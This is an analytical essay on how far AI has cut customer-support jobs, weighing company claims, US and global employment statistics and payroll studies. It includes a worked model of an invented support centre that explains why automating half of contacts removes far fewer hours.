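Companies have reasons to credit AI with cuts they would have made anyway. Executives are under pressure to show that they are embracing the technology, according to Slashdot's extract from Bloomberg, and replacing workers with AI sounds better to investors than having hired too many people. Gartner's Ross has warned that the story behind cuts labelled AI-driven is often "more nuanced", according to CX Today, and in February Gartner attributed recent reductions more to economic conditions than to automation alone. Finance Sector Union leader Julia Angrisano accused the Commonwealth Bank of using AI as "a cover for slashing secure jobs". Angrisano was campaigning at the time, but the bank's admission that it still needed the 45 workers made the accusation somewhat more credible.

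Kate Leggett of Forrester told CX Today that companies may also be moving money from staff to AI infrastructure. In that case AI is the reason for the cut, but it isn't doing the work of the people who left. Counts of AI layoffs include such cases. The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts* (2026) reports that the outplacement company Challenger, Gray and Christmas had linked more than 180,000 corporate job losses to AI since May 2023, 112,000 of them in 2026. The company relies on the reasons employers cite, so its total rises both when AI takes over more work and when AI becomes a more popular explanation.

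Other announcements obscure AI's role in job cuts, and some cuts are never announced. Salespeople at several technology companies told Bloomberg that they routinely pitch call-centre AI as a way to lower labour costs, while the industry usually says publicly that the technology helps workers do their jobs. A firm that shrinks through attrition or reduces an outsourcer's contract can avoid saying anything. The Johannesburg cuts became known only because people spoke to a reporter.

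Reports of reversals have a similar problem. Companies don't always publicise them, and Lucy Beaumont of SHL, a firm that makes tests for recruiters, told Bussewitz that some are embarrassed to admit a mistake after shareholders have welcomed the cuts. Successful automation gets even less attention, because a department that manages well with 20 fewer people isn't news. The reversals that do become public are reported repeatedly. Information Age, CX Today and Bussewitz's article all present Klarna's as a warning, usually without mentioning the growth in its AI agent's workload. Some of the experts who describe the trend also have a financial interest in it. SHL sells to employers that are hiring, and Robert Half, a staffing firm that Bussewitz also quotes, earns its money by finding them people.

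Gartner's surveys avoid most of this, because they question leaders even where nothing newsworthy happened. They still depend on each leader's opinion about why the department shrank. A manager who cut 50 jobs in a weak year, soon after buying a chatbot, may not know which of the two was responsible.

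## Has support employment fallen?

Unlike the company accounts, employment statistics don't depend on managers' explanations of why a team shrank. But each series counts a different group, and the trends differ. The number of customer service representatives in the United States has fallen quickly since 2023. Worldwide call-centre employment has fallen by about 5%, while the Philippine outsourcing industry has kept growing.

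### Official counts in the United States

Three American counts cover the occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers each year and also publishes a broader count, which includes the self-employed, as the starting point for its ten-year projections. The Census Bureau asks households what work their members do. A dash means there is no figure to compare.

| Year | Employer survey (May) | Base for projections | Household survey |
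|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | – | – | 2,450,337 |
| 2015 | 2,595,990 | – | – |
| 2019 | 2,919,230 | – | – |
| 2020 | 2,833,250 | – | – |
| 2022 | – | nearly 3 million | 2,996,554 |
| 2023 | 2,858,710 | – | – |
| 2024 | 2,725,930 | 2,814,000 | 3,011,622 |
| 2025 | 2,595,750 | 2,666,000 | – |

In the Bureau of Labor Statistics employer survey, the occupation gained about 323,000 jobs between 2015 and 2019 and had lost them all by 2025. Most of the losses came after 2023. Employment fell by 2% in the four years from 2019 to 2023, then by 4.6% in the year to May 2024 and, according to the Daily Herald, by 4.8% (130,180 jobs) in the year to May 2025. Total American employment grew by 0.8% in that last year. The bureau puts the survey's standard error for this occupation at 0.5%, or about 14,000 workers, so falls of 130,000 are much too large to be sampling noise. Each estimate pools several years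 of employers' answers, so the survey is slow to show a sudden change.

Exposure to AI did not by itself predict a fall in employment. The Bureau has flagged 18 occupations as exposed, which together have about 10 million jobs. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that their combined employment fell by just 0.2% in the year to May 2025, which is about 20,000 jobs. Customer service alone lost 130,000, so the other 17 must have gained about 110,000 in total, helped by fast growth among medical secretaries.

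In the household survey, by contrast, the number of customer service representatives rose by 0.5% between 2022 and 2024, according to Data USA, a site that republishes census data. People describe their own jobs in this survey, and some who call themselves customer service workers may have another title in their employer's records. The Census Bureau also changed how it estimates migration for the 2024 survey and advises users to compare percentages rather than totals, as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen explain in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026). The employer survey is better evidence here because employers classify the jobs from their payrolls and its data extend a year later.

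Lewis overstated the fall in the workforce by mixing two counts, reporting a drop of 218,000 when the projection base alone fell by 148,000. Lewis also claimed that the workforce had reached its 2034 forecast nine years early, which was only just wrong. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected a fall of 5.5% from 2024 to 2034, to about 2,659,000, and the 2025 base was still 7,000 above that. About 95% of the decline projected for ten years took place in the first year, although revisions between the two editions may explain some of it.

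The Bureau of Labor Statistics has again projected almost the same percentage decline, this time from the lower starting point. Its *Occupations with the largest job declines* forecasts 2,524,100 representatives in 2035, down 5.3%. If employment kept falling as it did in 2025, it would be below that level within a year. The Bureau expects "less demand", especially in retail, because of self-service systems, social media and mobile apps. It also expects 289,500 openings a year, all to replace people who leave the occupation. That is 15% fewer than the 341,700 it expected a year earlier, although the projected percentage decline in employment has hardly changed.

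Median pay rose 13%, from $19.08 an hour in May 2023 to $21.53 in May 2025, while employment fell by 9%. Median pay can rise even when weaker demand holds down individual wages. If employers reduce staff by hiring fewer beginners, the workers who remain are more experienced and better paid, so the median rises even if nobody gets a raise.

### Payroll records

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared how employment in each had changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

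They found no widespread displacement. Employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment since 2022 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81), compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

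The 19% covers all exposed jobs, from accountants to software developers, not just customer support. Customer service representatives are the second-largest occupation in the most exposed group. In recent data on how people use Anthropic's Claude, they also rank near the top among jobs where AI tends to carry out tasks instead of helping a person with them. Employment of young workers fell most in jobs of that kind. Brynjolfsson and colleagues chart customer service employment by age and list customer service among the occupations where early-career employment fell substantially, but they give no percentage for it in their discussion.

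The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Rates of leaving, whether by choice or dismissal, fell at least as much among young workers in the most exposed jobs as among those in the least exposed. This fits the hiring freezes and attrition that support leaders reported to Gartner.

Young workers can't account for the whole American decline in support, though. They make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample. Even if they made up a fifth of support workers, an 11% fall among them would shrink the occupation by only about 2%, and the employer survey shows a 9% fall in two years. Older support workers probably lost jobs too, and the payroll study probably doesn't show this because its broad groups mix support workers with executives and engineers, whose numbers grew. Consistent with this, in occupations where few workers have degrees, such as support, the gap between exposed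 and less exposed jobs extends to workers aged up to 30.

The size of the 19% fall is open to doubt. The gap between the most and least exposed jobs shrinks from 18% to 9% in comparisons of occupations with similar shares of graduates. Some of the fall also reverses a pandemic boom. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30, so about 17 points of the fall go beyond that reversal. The sample also leaves out firms that opened or closed after January 2021 and has few very small ones.

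Between 2022 and 2024, the employment gap for young workers in exposed jobs was 13.2% in the payroll sample but 2.2% in a national household survey, with a margin of error running from a 5.5% gap to a 1.1% advantage for exposed jobs. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services (23.1% and 21.3%) and differ most for education, health and public administration. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revised paper, reports that estimates adjusting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to small choices in the method. The direction of the payroll result seems fairly secure, but 19% is probably too high for the economy as a whole.

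### Online profiles

Neither American source covers workers abroad, many of whom work for outsourcers. The workforce data company Revelio Labs estimates headcounts worldwide from profiles on professional networking sites. Its *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in only eight of the 70 quarterly readings since 2009. Those were the latest eight, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

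The decline began in high-income countries, which fits the American figures. In middle-income countries, call-centre headcount rose in step with other office jobs until ChatGPT's release, then stalled or fell while the other jobs kept growing. A general slowdown in those economies would presumably have held back both.

Online profiles are an unreliable way to count call-centre workers, because many workers never post one and those who lose a job may be slow to update theirs. Missing profiles matter most if they are more common in some countries than others. If a job moves from Ohio to Manila and the new worker is less likely to have a profile, the measured world total falls although no job has disappeared. A company can weight its data to correct for this, but the weights are only as accurate as the official counts behind them, which are scarce for call centres in poorer countries. Problems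 with the profiles alone are unlikely to explain a fall that has lasted two years and is still deepening, but the 5.3% figure could easily be off by a percentage point or two.

### The Philippines and the unemployment argument

The Philippine outsourcing industry has grown throughout this period, to about 1.9 million workers at the end of 2025, according to Human Resources Director. The world total could still be shrinking.

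The Philippine figure also covers back-office and technology work, whereas Revelio counts only call-centre jobs. If call-centre work stalled while other office work grew, as Revelio found in middle-income countries generally, the sector would still have grown. The Philippines can also gain jobs that other countries lose. If the world total fell by about 900,000 jobs while Philippine call centres added 200,000, the rest of the world would have lost about 1.1 million. The Philippine figures come from an industry association, which uses its own methods and has an interest in reporting growth, although it has cut its job targets.

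Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, goes much further and takes falling unemployment in the Philippines and India as a sign that AI has not displaced offshore workers. Rogelberg reports in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that Slok expects any displacement of office workers to appear first in these countries, because outsourcing "accounts for a large share of employment" there. Since 2021, unemployment has fallen from 9% to about 5% in the Philippines and from around 7% to 6% in India. Slok thinks cheaper service is leading companies to buy more of it.

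The outsourcing sector employs too small a share of workers for the argument to hold. If about 50 million people in the Philippines have jobs, the whole sector employs 3.8% of them, and a 5% fall in the sector would remove 95,000 jobs. With unemployment at 5%, the labour force is about 52.6 million, so the rate would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points even if all 95,000 people stayed unemployed. Raising it by a full point would take 526,000 lost jobs, more than a quarter of the sector. The results are similar with 45 or 55 million workers. In India, where the workforce is many times larger, losing the same number of jobs would barely change the rate.

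The fall in Philippine unemployment is also weak evidence about outsourcing. The drop of four percentage points equals about 2.1 million people, more than the outsourcing sector employs in total, so most of the improvement must have come from elsewhere. The comparison also starts in 2021, during the pandemic, when unemployment was unusually high.

People who lose call-centre work also often find other jobs. Revelio Labs found that half of those who moved on went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% reached better-paid work in technical support, customer success, software or data. A call-centre worker who takes a lower-paid shop job has been displaced but does not raise the unemployment rate. The rate also excludes graduates who were not hired and who stay in education or stop looking for work. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) similarly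 suggests that AI's effects in the United States may be appearing as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment.

Slok shows that Philippine outsourcing grew every year from 2016 to 2025. This is better evidence than the unemployment figures, and it rules out a collapse in the sector. It can't show that AI caused the growth, because companies moving work out of richer countries would produce the same rise.

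### What "no effect" can rule out

Studies that compare exposed jobs with less exposed ones across a whole economy have mostly found no clear fall in employment. The best-known case is Denmark, where the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard asked workers in 11 exposed occupations, including customer support, about their use of AI chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports that any effects were smaller than 1% and contrasts this with the falls in junior hiring found in American studies.

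Humlum and Vestergaard have since updated their work. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) reports that the newer results include a decline among young workers, but that it isn't concentrated in workplaces that encourage chatbot use. This counts against staff use of chatbots as the cause, but is less informative about AI agents. A bank whose software answers customers may need fewer support workers whether or not it encourages the remaining ones to use ChatGPT, so comparing workplaces by whether they encourage chatbot use could miss the kind of substitution that matters most in support.

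A result of "no significant effect" means only that the estimate's margin of error includes zero. Suppose AI has removed 2% of the jobs in a group of occupations, and a survey can measure employment there to within four percentage points either way. The survey will most likely find no significant change, because it can rule out a 10% loss but not a 2% loss. To interpret a null result, we need to know how large an effect to expect and whether the study could have detected it.

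Employed adults in the United States spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, and reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. Meng and Chen calculate that each hour of use saved roughly 0.36 of an hour. If employers turned all of that saving into fewer jobs, employment would fall by about 0.36% for every 1% of working time spent with AI. Meng and Chen call this full conversion. It is an extreme case because it assumes workers use none of the saved time to serve more customers.

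Meng and Chen then re-estimated the Budget Lab at Yale's earlier comparison of exposed and less exposed jobs, using the government's monthly household survey. The largest employment loss consistent with the data was 0.39% for every 1% of working time, slightly more than if employers had turned every hour saved into lost employment. A second re-estimate gave 0.45%, against a benchmark of 0.35%. So a loss as large as the time saved might not have shown up in these surveys, but the results are also consistent with no loss. Meng and Chen stress that the calculation depends on assumptions, especially that workers' use of AI rises in proportion to their occupation's measured exposure.

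Another analysis covers 686 occupations in the employer survey between May 2022 and May 2025. Its standard error would have to shrink by 51% to 64% for the result to exclude full conversion. If the error were ordinary sampling noise, that would take roughly four to eight times as much data. Waiting for the effect to grow is easier than making the measurement that precise.

The null results are also a poor guide to support work because time-use surveys measure workers' own use of AI, which leaves out chats that an AI agent finishes alone. Taobao's AI agent finished about 2% of chats alone, and some firms now report much higher shares. A benchmark based on workers' own use would understate how much employment could fall in those firms.

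A null result can still rule out a large effect. The household survey that found a 2.2% gap for young workers could not exclude a gap of 5%, but it did exclude the payroll sample's 13%. American support employment clearly fell, since the drop of 130,000 in one year is about nine times the survey's standard error. The cause of the drop is uncertain.

### Other causes

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, and higher rates lead firms to hire less. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared jobs with similar sensitivity to interest rates, the gap for young workers barely changed (17.8% against 17.9%). Their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect on office work. Meng and Chen cite a Census Bureau study by Tucker, which found a 12.4% fall in employment among 22- to 24-year-olds and attributed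 up to a quarter of it to monetary policy. Meng and Chen also found similar relative declines around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, before generative AI existed.

A general hiring slowdown would reduce employment in support more than in most jobs because so many support workers leave. If 30% leave each year, a centre that replaces five out of every six shrinks by 5% a year, which is about how much American support employment fell in the year to May 2025. Anything that makes a centre cautious about hiring could have this effect. But Revelio's comparison with other office jobs, and the growth in total American employment, suggest that something more specific to support also contributed.

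The end of the pandemic hiring surge explains falling employment less well in customer support than at technology companies. The employer survey shows fewer representatives in May 2020 and May 2023 than in 2019. There may have been a brief surge between those dates, especially as the survey smooths sudden changes, but employment in 2025 was 11% below its 2019 level, a much larger fall than a return to normal would explain.

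Offshoring could explain much of the American decline. Rogelberg gives monthly pay of roughly $243 to $1,948 for Filipino call-centre workers, against an average of about $2,866 in the United States. According to the industry's roadmap, the Philippine sector has added about half a million workers since 2022, while the American employer survey shows a loss of 263,000 between 2023 and 2025. In principle, the Philippines alone could have absorbed all the lost American jobs, although many of its new workers do other kinds of work or serve other countries. But offshoring can't explain a fall in the world total, because moving a job leaves that total unchanged. Revelio's 5.3% is therefore important evidence that some support work is disappearing, which is why the gaps in profile data matter so much.

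Some apparent losses may be changes in job titles or duties. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) analysed 9.4 million American job advertisements from 2021 to mid-2025. From the third quarter of 2023, the advertised work became less exposed to AI. Just over half of that change came from employers advertising different jobs, and about 39% from employers rewriting the tasks within similar jobs. A support worker whose employer now calls her an AI specialist leaves the official count of customer service representatives without losing her job. Many support leaders told Gartner that they were hiring such specialists, but a few specialists per support centre would not offset losses as large as those in the United States.

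AI probably caused a substantial part of the fall in American support employment, but well short of all of it. Gartner's 2026 survey implies that AI removed between about 2% and 5% of support jobs a year, depending on how many hiring freezes it caused. American support employment fell by 4.8% in the year to May 2025, but the survey covers a later period, when the software was better and more firms had installed it. Employment had already fallen by 4.6% in the year to May 2024, and in 2024 automation of every kind finished only about a tenth of American web chats. Much of the early decline must therefore have come from older self-service software, offshoring and cautious hiring, and generative AI added to it later.

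## Why does automating half the contacts not remove half the jobs?

Some firms report that AI resolves half or more of their customers' conversations, yet support employment has fallen by only a few per cent a year. Loose definitions of "resolved" explain part of the difference. Much of the rest arises because AI usually takes the shortest contacts first, so automating half the contacts removes less than half the hours that firms pay workers for.

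### An invented support centre

In a hypothetical support centre, 60 of every 100 contacts are easy and take a worker five minutes each. The other 40 are hard and take 15 minutes each. Workers therefore spend 300 minutes on the easy contacts and 600 on the hard ones, 900 in all.

The company installs an AI agent that handles 50 of the easy contacts. These are half of all contacts but take up only 250 of the 900 minutes, or 27.8%. A fifth of those customers come back and reach a worker, who needs eight minutes for each because she also has to find out what answer the software gave them. That adds 80 minutes. Contacts also grow by 10%, with the same mix of easy and hard. People have to check the AI agent's answers and update its instructions, which takes 3% of the original hours.

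| Step | Minutes of human work | Compared with the original 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI agent | 900 | – |
| AI takes 50 easy contacts | 650 | −27.8% |
| Ten customers come back, at eight minutes each | 730 | −18.9% |
| Contacts grow by 10% | 803 | −10.8% |
| Workers spend 27 minutes overseeing the AI | 830 | −7.8% |

The company has automated half its contacts and cut human work by 7.8%. The same calculation works for any centre:

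remaining hours = (1 + g)(1 − s + r) + m

s is the share of handling time that AI takes over, r is the work that comes back, g is the growth in contacts, and m is the time spent on oversight. All but g are fractions of the original hours. In the example, s is 0.278, r is 0.089, g is 0.10 and m is 0.03, which gives 0.922.

The usual mistake is to use the share of contacts as s. The correct s is that share multiplied by the average length of the contacts AI takes and divided by the average length of all contacts. In the example, that is 50% × 5 ÷ 9, or 27.8%. In Forrester's staffing model, each point of containment removes a point of front-line jobs, which in effect sets s equal to containment and r and g to zero.

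### Which term matters most?

Adding one percentage point to any of the four terms changes the remaining hours by 0.8 to 1.1 points, so the result is about equally sensitive to all four. A term therefore matters more the further it is likely to be from zero, or from the number a forecaster would naively use. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Cut in hours |
|---|---|
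| None | 7.8% |
| AI takes half of the easy contacts and half of the hard ones | 32.2% |
| No extra customers come back | 17.6% |
| Contacts don't grow | 15.9% |
| Oversight takes no time | 10.8% |

The mix of contacts matters most by a wide margin. The 32.2% cut is slightly too high because it leaves the returned work at 80 minutes, and a hard contact that comes back would take longer than an easy one. If hard contacts took 60% longer the second time, as the easy ones do in the example, the cut would be about 24%, still the largest in the table.

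AI can also shorten contacts that it doesn't finish, and the minutes saved count towards s. ContactBabel reported in *Contact Centre Queue Length Quadruples Since 2013, Driving Poor CX* that post-call work, such as writing notes and updating databases, takes about 20% of a British call. Suppose software halved that work on the 50 contacts that the AI agent leaves to people. The resulting 10% saving is plausible for an assist tool, since the field experiments implied savings of anything from about 1% to 13%. It would save another 65 minutes, raise s to 35% and double the cut in hours, to 15.7%. The containment rate would still be 50%, so containment alone is a poor guide to staffing.

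### The easy contacts go first

Companies have good reasons to automate easy contacts first, since these are common, a standard procedure usually covers them, and mistakes do little harm. Alibaba let its AI agent handle only standardised problems. *Customer Service Operations* (Dada, Hathaway and Kagan, 2026) describes the same practice at BlackBeltHelp, a company that answers support requests for universities. Its engineers train a chatbot on the most frequent questions, then gradually add rarer and more complex ones.

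If easy contacts leave the queue, the average length of those that remain should rise. In the invented centre it rises from 9 minutes to 13, or 44%, though no worker has become slower. Real calls have lengthened by similar amounts, over a much longer time. ContactBabel found that the typical British service call takes 48% longer than in 2013, and linked the change to simple work moving to self-service. In the United States, Contact Center Pipeline (2025) reported that the typical service call was 38% longer than in 2012. Most of this happened before companies had AI agents that could hold a conversation, so it is evidence about self-service in general.

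*AI Is Making South African Call-Centre Work Harder, Not Just Fewer* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that South African outsourcers now describe the same pattern with AI, which takes the routine calls and leaves workers with harder problems that take longer. The claim comes from industry leaders and is not backed by measurements. But MaxContact's survey of British managers found an average handling time of 7.8 minutes, unchanged from the year before. One year without change is weak evidence, particularly if assist tools were shortening some calls while the harder mix was lengthening others, but it suggests that AI has not yet transformed the mix of calls at the typical British centre.

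Average call length can also rise for a reason other than the mix of calls. Contact Center Pipeline notes that managers now care less about call duration and have let calls run longer to improve service. If the average rises only because the mix has changed, there is no extra work, and a forecaster who has already used the right s and then adds an allowance for longer calls counts the same effect twice. Work does increase when calls take longer than the same calls used to. If workers spent one extra minute on each of the 50 contacts that remain in the invented centre, the cut in hours would shrink from 7.8% to 1.7%.

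Both causes may have contributed at HMRC, where working hours fell far less than the number of calls answered. The National Audit Office found that the average call took more than 15 minutes in 2023–24. More taxpayers also have complicated affairs, such as several employers at once, which would lengthen calls regardless of any changes to HMRC's website.

### Customers who come back

Containment includes customers who give up. Those who give up for good reduce the firm's staffing needs just as customers whose problem the AI solved do, even though neither the AI nor an agent solved theirs. Those who give up on the software and then phone still need an agent. In HMRC's 2022 survey of individual taxpayers, 69% of those who had used both the phone and online services said they phoned because they could not resolve the issue online.

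The invented centre's rate of one in five is close to some published figures. *Voice AI in the Contact Centre*, which argues for buying voice AI, says that 21% of web self-service sessions end in a phone call and that 25% of emails and web chats escalate to a person. But it doesn't compare these figures with what happens when a person handles the customer from the start.

Repeat contacts are common after human service too. Workers handled nearly all the Taobao chats, and 43% of those chats led to a repeat contact. Customers said that HMRC's advisers had satisfactorily resolved 71% of the calls they handled in the first eleven months of 2023–24. ICAEW's *Opinions mixed on HMRC performance for 2025/26* (2026) reports a six-week study by two professional bodies, in which tax advisers calling HMRC for their clients fully resolved their query in only 34% of the cases where they got through. ICAEW,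 one of the two bodies, represents accountants and was campaigning for better service, so the figure may be too low.

The original 900 minutes already include customers coming back after a worker failed to solve their problem, so the r term should count only the extra returns, beyond those that would have followed a conversation with a person. If 43% of the 50 easy customers, about 21 people, would have come back anyway, then an AI agent that causes ten extra returns would be a poor one, because about 31 of the 50 would come back after dealing with it.

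The trial at Alibaba suggests a smaller r. Wang and colleagues measured a rise in repeat contacts of only 2.3 percentage points, with a margin of error that reaches about 5 points. The invented centre would cut its hours by 16.4% if repeat contacts rose by 2.3 points, and by 15% if they rose by 5.

Two things could make r larger elsewhere. First, Alibaba gave its AI agent under 6% of chats and had a worker supervise each one, while a firm that wants to automate half of its contacts has to include less standard problems and probably can't supervise them all. Second, failed attempts can add work. At Alibaba, chats that the AI agent started and a person finished ran 10% to 50% longer than similar chats that a person handled throughout. If the invented centre's AI agent also tried 25 of the hard contacts before passing them on, and each then took a worker 20% longer, that would add 75 minutes,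 almost as much as the ten returning customers. The real increase might be smaller, since Alibaba's measure covers the whole chat and not just the worker's part. Without such data, a forecaster might reasonably put r anywhere from 1% to 10% of the original hours.

### Growth, oversight and what counts as substitution

The work that AI leaves for people grows in proportion to the number of contacts. If contacts grew by about 20% and nothing else changed, the invented centre would need as many hours as before. If they grew by 16%, as Gartner expected for support contacts between 2024 and 2028, it would need just under 3% fewer hours.

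AI would still have replaced more than 3% of the work. With 10% more contacts, the centre would have needed 990 minutes without the AI agent, and it now needs 830. AI has therefore replaced about 16% of the work the company would otherwise have paid for, while hours have fallen by 7.8% compared with last year's payroll. Both figures are correct, so a firm can report the first while a government statistic shows the second.

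The 16% figure applies only if contacts would have grown anyway. If customers ask more questions only because the AI agent is quick and always available, the new workload should be compared with the original 900 minutes. The extra questions would probably also be easy. If all ten extra contacts were easy, the AI agent took them all and a fifth of them came back, the centre would need 773 minutes, a cut of 14%. Because the formula uses a single growth rate, it understates the savings when the growth is in simple questions and overstates them when it is in complaints.

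Nobody has published a good estimate of oversight, the smallest term in the example. The example's 3% means three full-time people in a centre of 100 workers. More than half of the support leaders in Gartner's 2026 survey had hired specialists to support AI, but the published results don't include how many they hired. Oversight also differs from the other three terms because somebody has to maintain the AI agent's instructions whether it takes 10% of contacts or 60%. It therefore weighs most heavily on small centres and those just starting to automate.

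### Do small teams lose efficiency?

Team size is another reason to expect jobs to fall more slowly than work. Customers arrive unevenly, so a centre needs some spare workers for busy moments. A large team can share its spare workers, whereas in a small team one person may sit idle while customers queue for a colleague on another line. A centre that AI has shrunk would therefore need more spare workers relative to its size.

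The square-root staffing rule puts a size on this effect. As van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, explain, planners start with the load, the number of workers who would be busy on average if nobody ever had to wait. They then add spare workers in proportion to the square root of the load:

workers = load + β × √load

The square root reflects chance variation in demand. When customers arrive independently, the number who need help at any moment varies around its average by roughly the square root of that average. A load of 100 typically varies by about 10, or 10%, while a load of 4 varies by about 2, or 50%. The company chooses β, and a higher value means shorter queues. With β = 1, van Leeuwaarden and colleagues' simplest approximation implies that about one customer in six has to wait, though it tends to understate the true share.

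With β = 1, a load of 100 needs 110 workers and a load of 50 needs 57, so halving the load cuts staff by 48%. The two-point difference comes from the loss of pooling, and it is tiny next to the effect of the contact mix. If the load falls by the 7.8% in the worked example, staff falls by 7.5% under the rule.

Automating half the contacts cuts a smaller share of jobs in a small team. The boot shop's 200 hours of contacts over a 40-hour week make a load of five, which needs seven workers on shift under the rule. Half that load needs four, a cut of 43%. A large centre can have the same problem if it divides its workers into specialist teams because only hard contacts are left. Suppose the centre with a remaining load of 50 splits into five teams that can't take each other's contacts, each with a load of ten. Each team needs 13 workers, so the centre needs 65, a cut of 41% from the original 110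 rather than 48%.

Firms can also get around the problem by sending calls to an outsourcer at busy times. *Staffing Call Centers with Uncertain Arrival Rates and Co-sourcing* (2014) combines this arrangement with square-root staffing for centres that can't predict how many customers will call. An AI agent can similarly absorb a sudden rush of simple questions, since it can talk to a practically unlimited number of customers at once. On balance, the pooling argument explains little of the gap between the share of contacts automated and the share of jobs removed, except in small teams, on night shifts and for rarely used languages.

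### Spending the saved hours on service

A company that needs fewer hours to provide the same service can instead keep the hours and improve the service. Dada and colleagues modelled this choice. In their model, a first-line worker makes a series of attempts to solve the customer's problem, and each attempt takes time and has some chance of success. After a failed attempt, the worker can try again, pass the customer to an expert with an explanation, or transfer the customer without one. It is better to transfer early when the queue is long, but the worker can keep trying when it is short.

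In Dada and colleagues' model, a company decides how many workers to employ, how much to train its chatbot and when workers should transfer customers, and customers respond by choosing a channel. In some numerical examples, adding a chatbot did not reduce the most profitable number of workers, because the company did better by letting them spend longer on each customer. A profit-seeking company could therefore rationally keep its staff, but the examples don't show how many companies are in that position, because the result depends on wages and the cost of training the chatbot.

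A support centre that is short of staff can save hours through automation without having surplus workers. In January 2024 HMRC forecast that its budget for the coming year would leave it with 950 fewer people, or 6%, than it needed to meet its service targets. A centre in that position can save 6% of its hours before it has any surplus workers. When HMRC closed its Self Assessment helpline for three months in 2023, the closure freed 350 staff and helped it work through a backlog of other cases.

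Calls to HMRC fell 13%, from 33.5 million in 2024–25 to 29.1 million in 2025–26, according to ICAEW. Over the same year the share of attempts to reach an adviser that succeeded rose from 71.5% to 85.1%, and the average wait fell from almost 19 minutes to under 13. If those shares applied to all calls, advisers would have answered about 24.8 million, up from 24.0 million. Some callers never ask for an adviser, so these totals are inexact, but customers clearly got much of the benefit as shorter waits. HMRC had not yet achieved the efficiencies it expected from digital services, according to the National Audit Office's *HM Revenue Customs Overview 2024 25* (2025).

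### From hours to jobs

Suppose the invented centre employs 100 people and wants to turn its 7.8% saving into a smaller payroll. It then needs about 92 workers. At the American attrition rate of 30% a year, about 30 people leave anyway, so the centre hires 22 replacements instead of 30 and dismisses nobody. If it stops hiring, it reaches 92 in about three months.

Applicants lose out, as they would with an assist tool, because hiring falls by 27% that year. A year later the centre hires about 28 people, close to the old number, because the slightly smaller team still loses 30% of its members. A one-off saving therefore cuts hiring sharply but temporarily, and only repeated savings would keep it low.

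A patient company could make much larger cuts through attrition, since a complete hiring freeze at 30% annual turnover halves the staff in just under two years. Some support workforces turn over at about that rate or faster. Von Maltitz (2026) writes in *How SA is making new call centre jobs stick with AI* that frontline phone work has some of the highest turnover of any job in the world, though his company, 1Stream, sells to call centres and has an interest in the problem. The Taobao workers in Alibaba's trial had worked there for 12.5 months on average, and most had joined eight or nine months earlier, although recent expansion could also explain such short tenures.

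People quit call centres partly because other call centres are hiring, so a hiring freeze across the industry would probably lower attrition. With attrition at 10% a year, a complete freeze would take about nine months to reduce headcount by 7.8% and more than six years to halve it. Companies that wanted to move faster would have to dismiss people. Workers also leave regardless of skill, and a centre whose AI agent handles the easy contacts needs people who can handle the hard ones. It may have to recruit experienced workers while it still has too many beginners.

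A company can also make the cut through an outsourcing contract. If an outsourcer supplies 40 of the invented centre's 100 workers, the company can take all eight jobs from the contract and keep its own 60 staff. The outsourcer may then move those eight people to another client or reduce its headcount through attrition, so neither firm has to announce a layoff.

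## What do cost, demand, law and customers' preferences change?

A firm that could run its support centre with fewer people may still decide not to, for reasons that tests of the software don't measure. AI has to cost less than the worker it would replace, who may already be in a lower-wage country such as the Philippines. Cheaper service may also lead customers to contact the firm more often, which could leave more work for staff. Some countries now require firms to let customers reach a person, and some customers insist on one even where the law doesn't require it.

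### What does a resolved problem cost?

The average American service call takes about 14 minutes of paid time, because workers in ContactBabel's survey spent only half their hours talking. At the median American wage in May 2025, those 14 minutes cost $5.10. According to SQM Group, resolving a problem takes 1.4 calls on average, so each resolved problem costs about $7 in wages. The table repeats this calculation using the monthly pay Rogelberg gives for both countries, assuming a 40-hour week and the same pace of work everywhere.

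| Worker | Hourly pay | Pay per call | Pay per resolved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, official median | $21.53 | $5.10 | $7.14 |
| United States, average on the job site Indeed | $16.53 | $3.92 | $5.48 |
| Philippines, top of the range | $11.24 | $2.66 | $3.73 |
| Philippines, bottom of the range | $1.40 | $0.33 | $0.46 |

The full cost is higher, because employers also pay for benefits, supervisors, software and, offshore, the outsourcer's profit.

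Intercom charges $0.99 for each problem its AI agent resolves. If 43% of those customers came back within a week, as happened across the Taobao chats, the price per problem that stayed solved would be $1.74. That is a quarter of the American wage cost, but many Filipino workers cost less.

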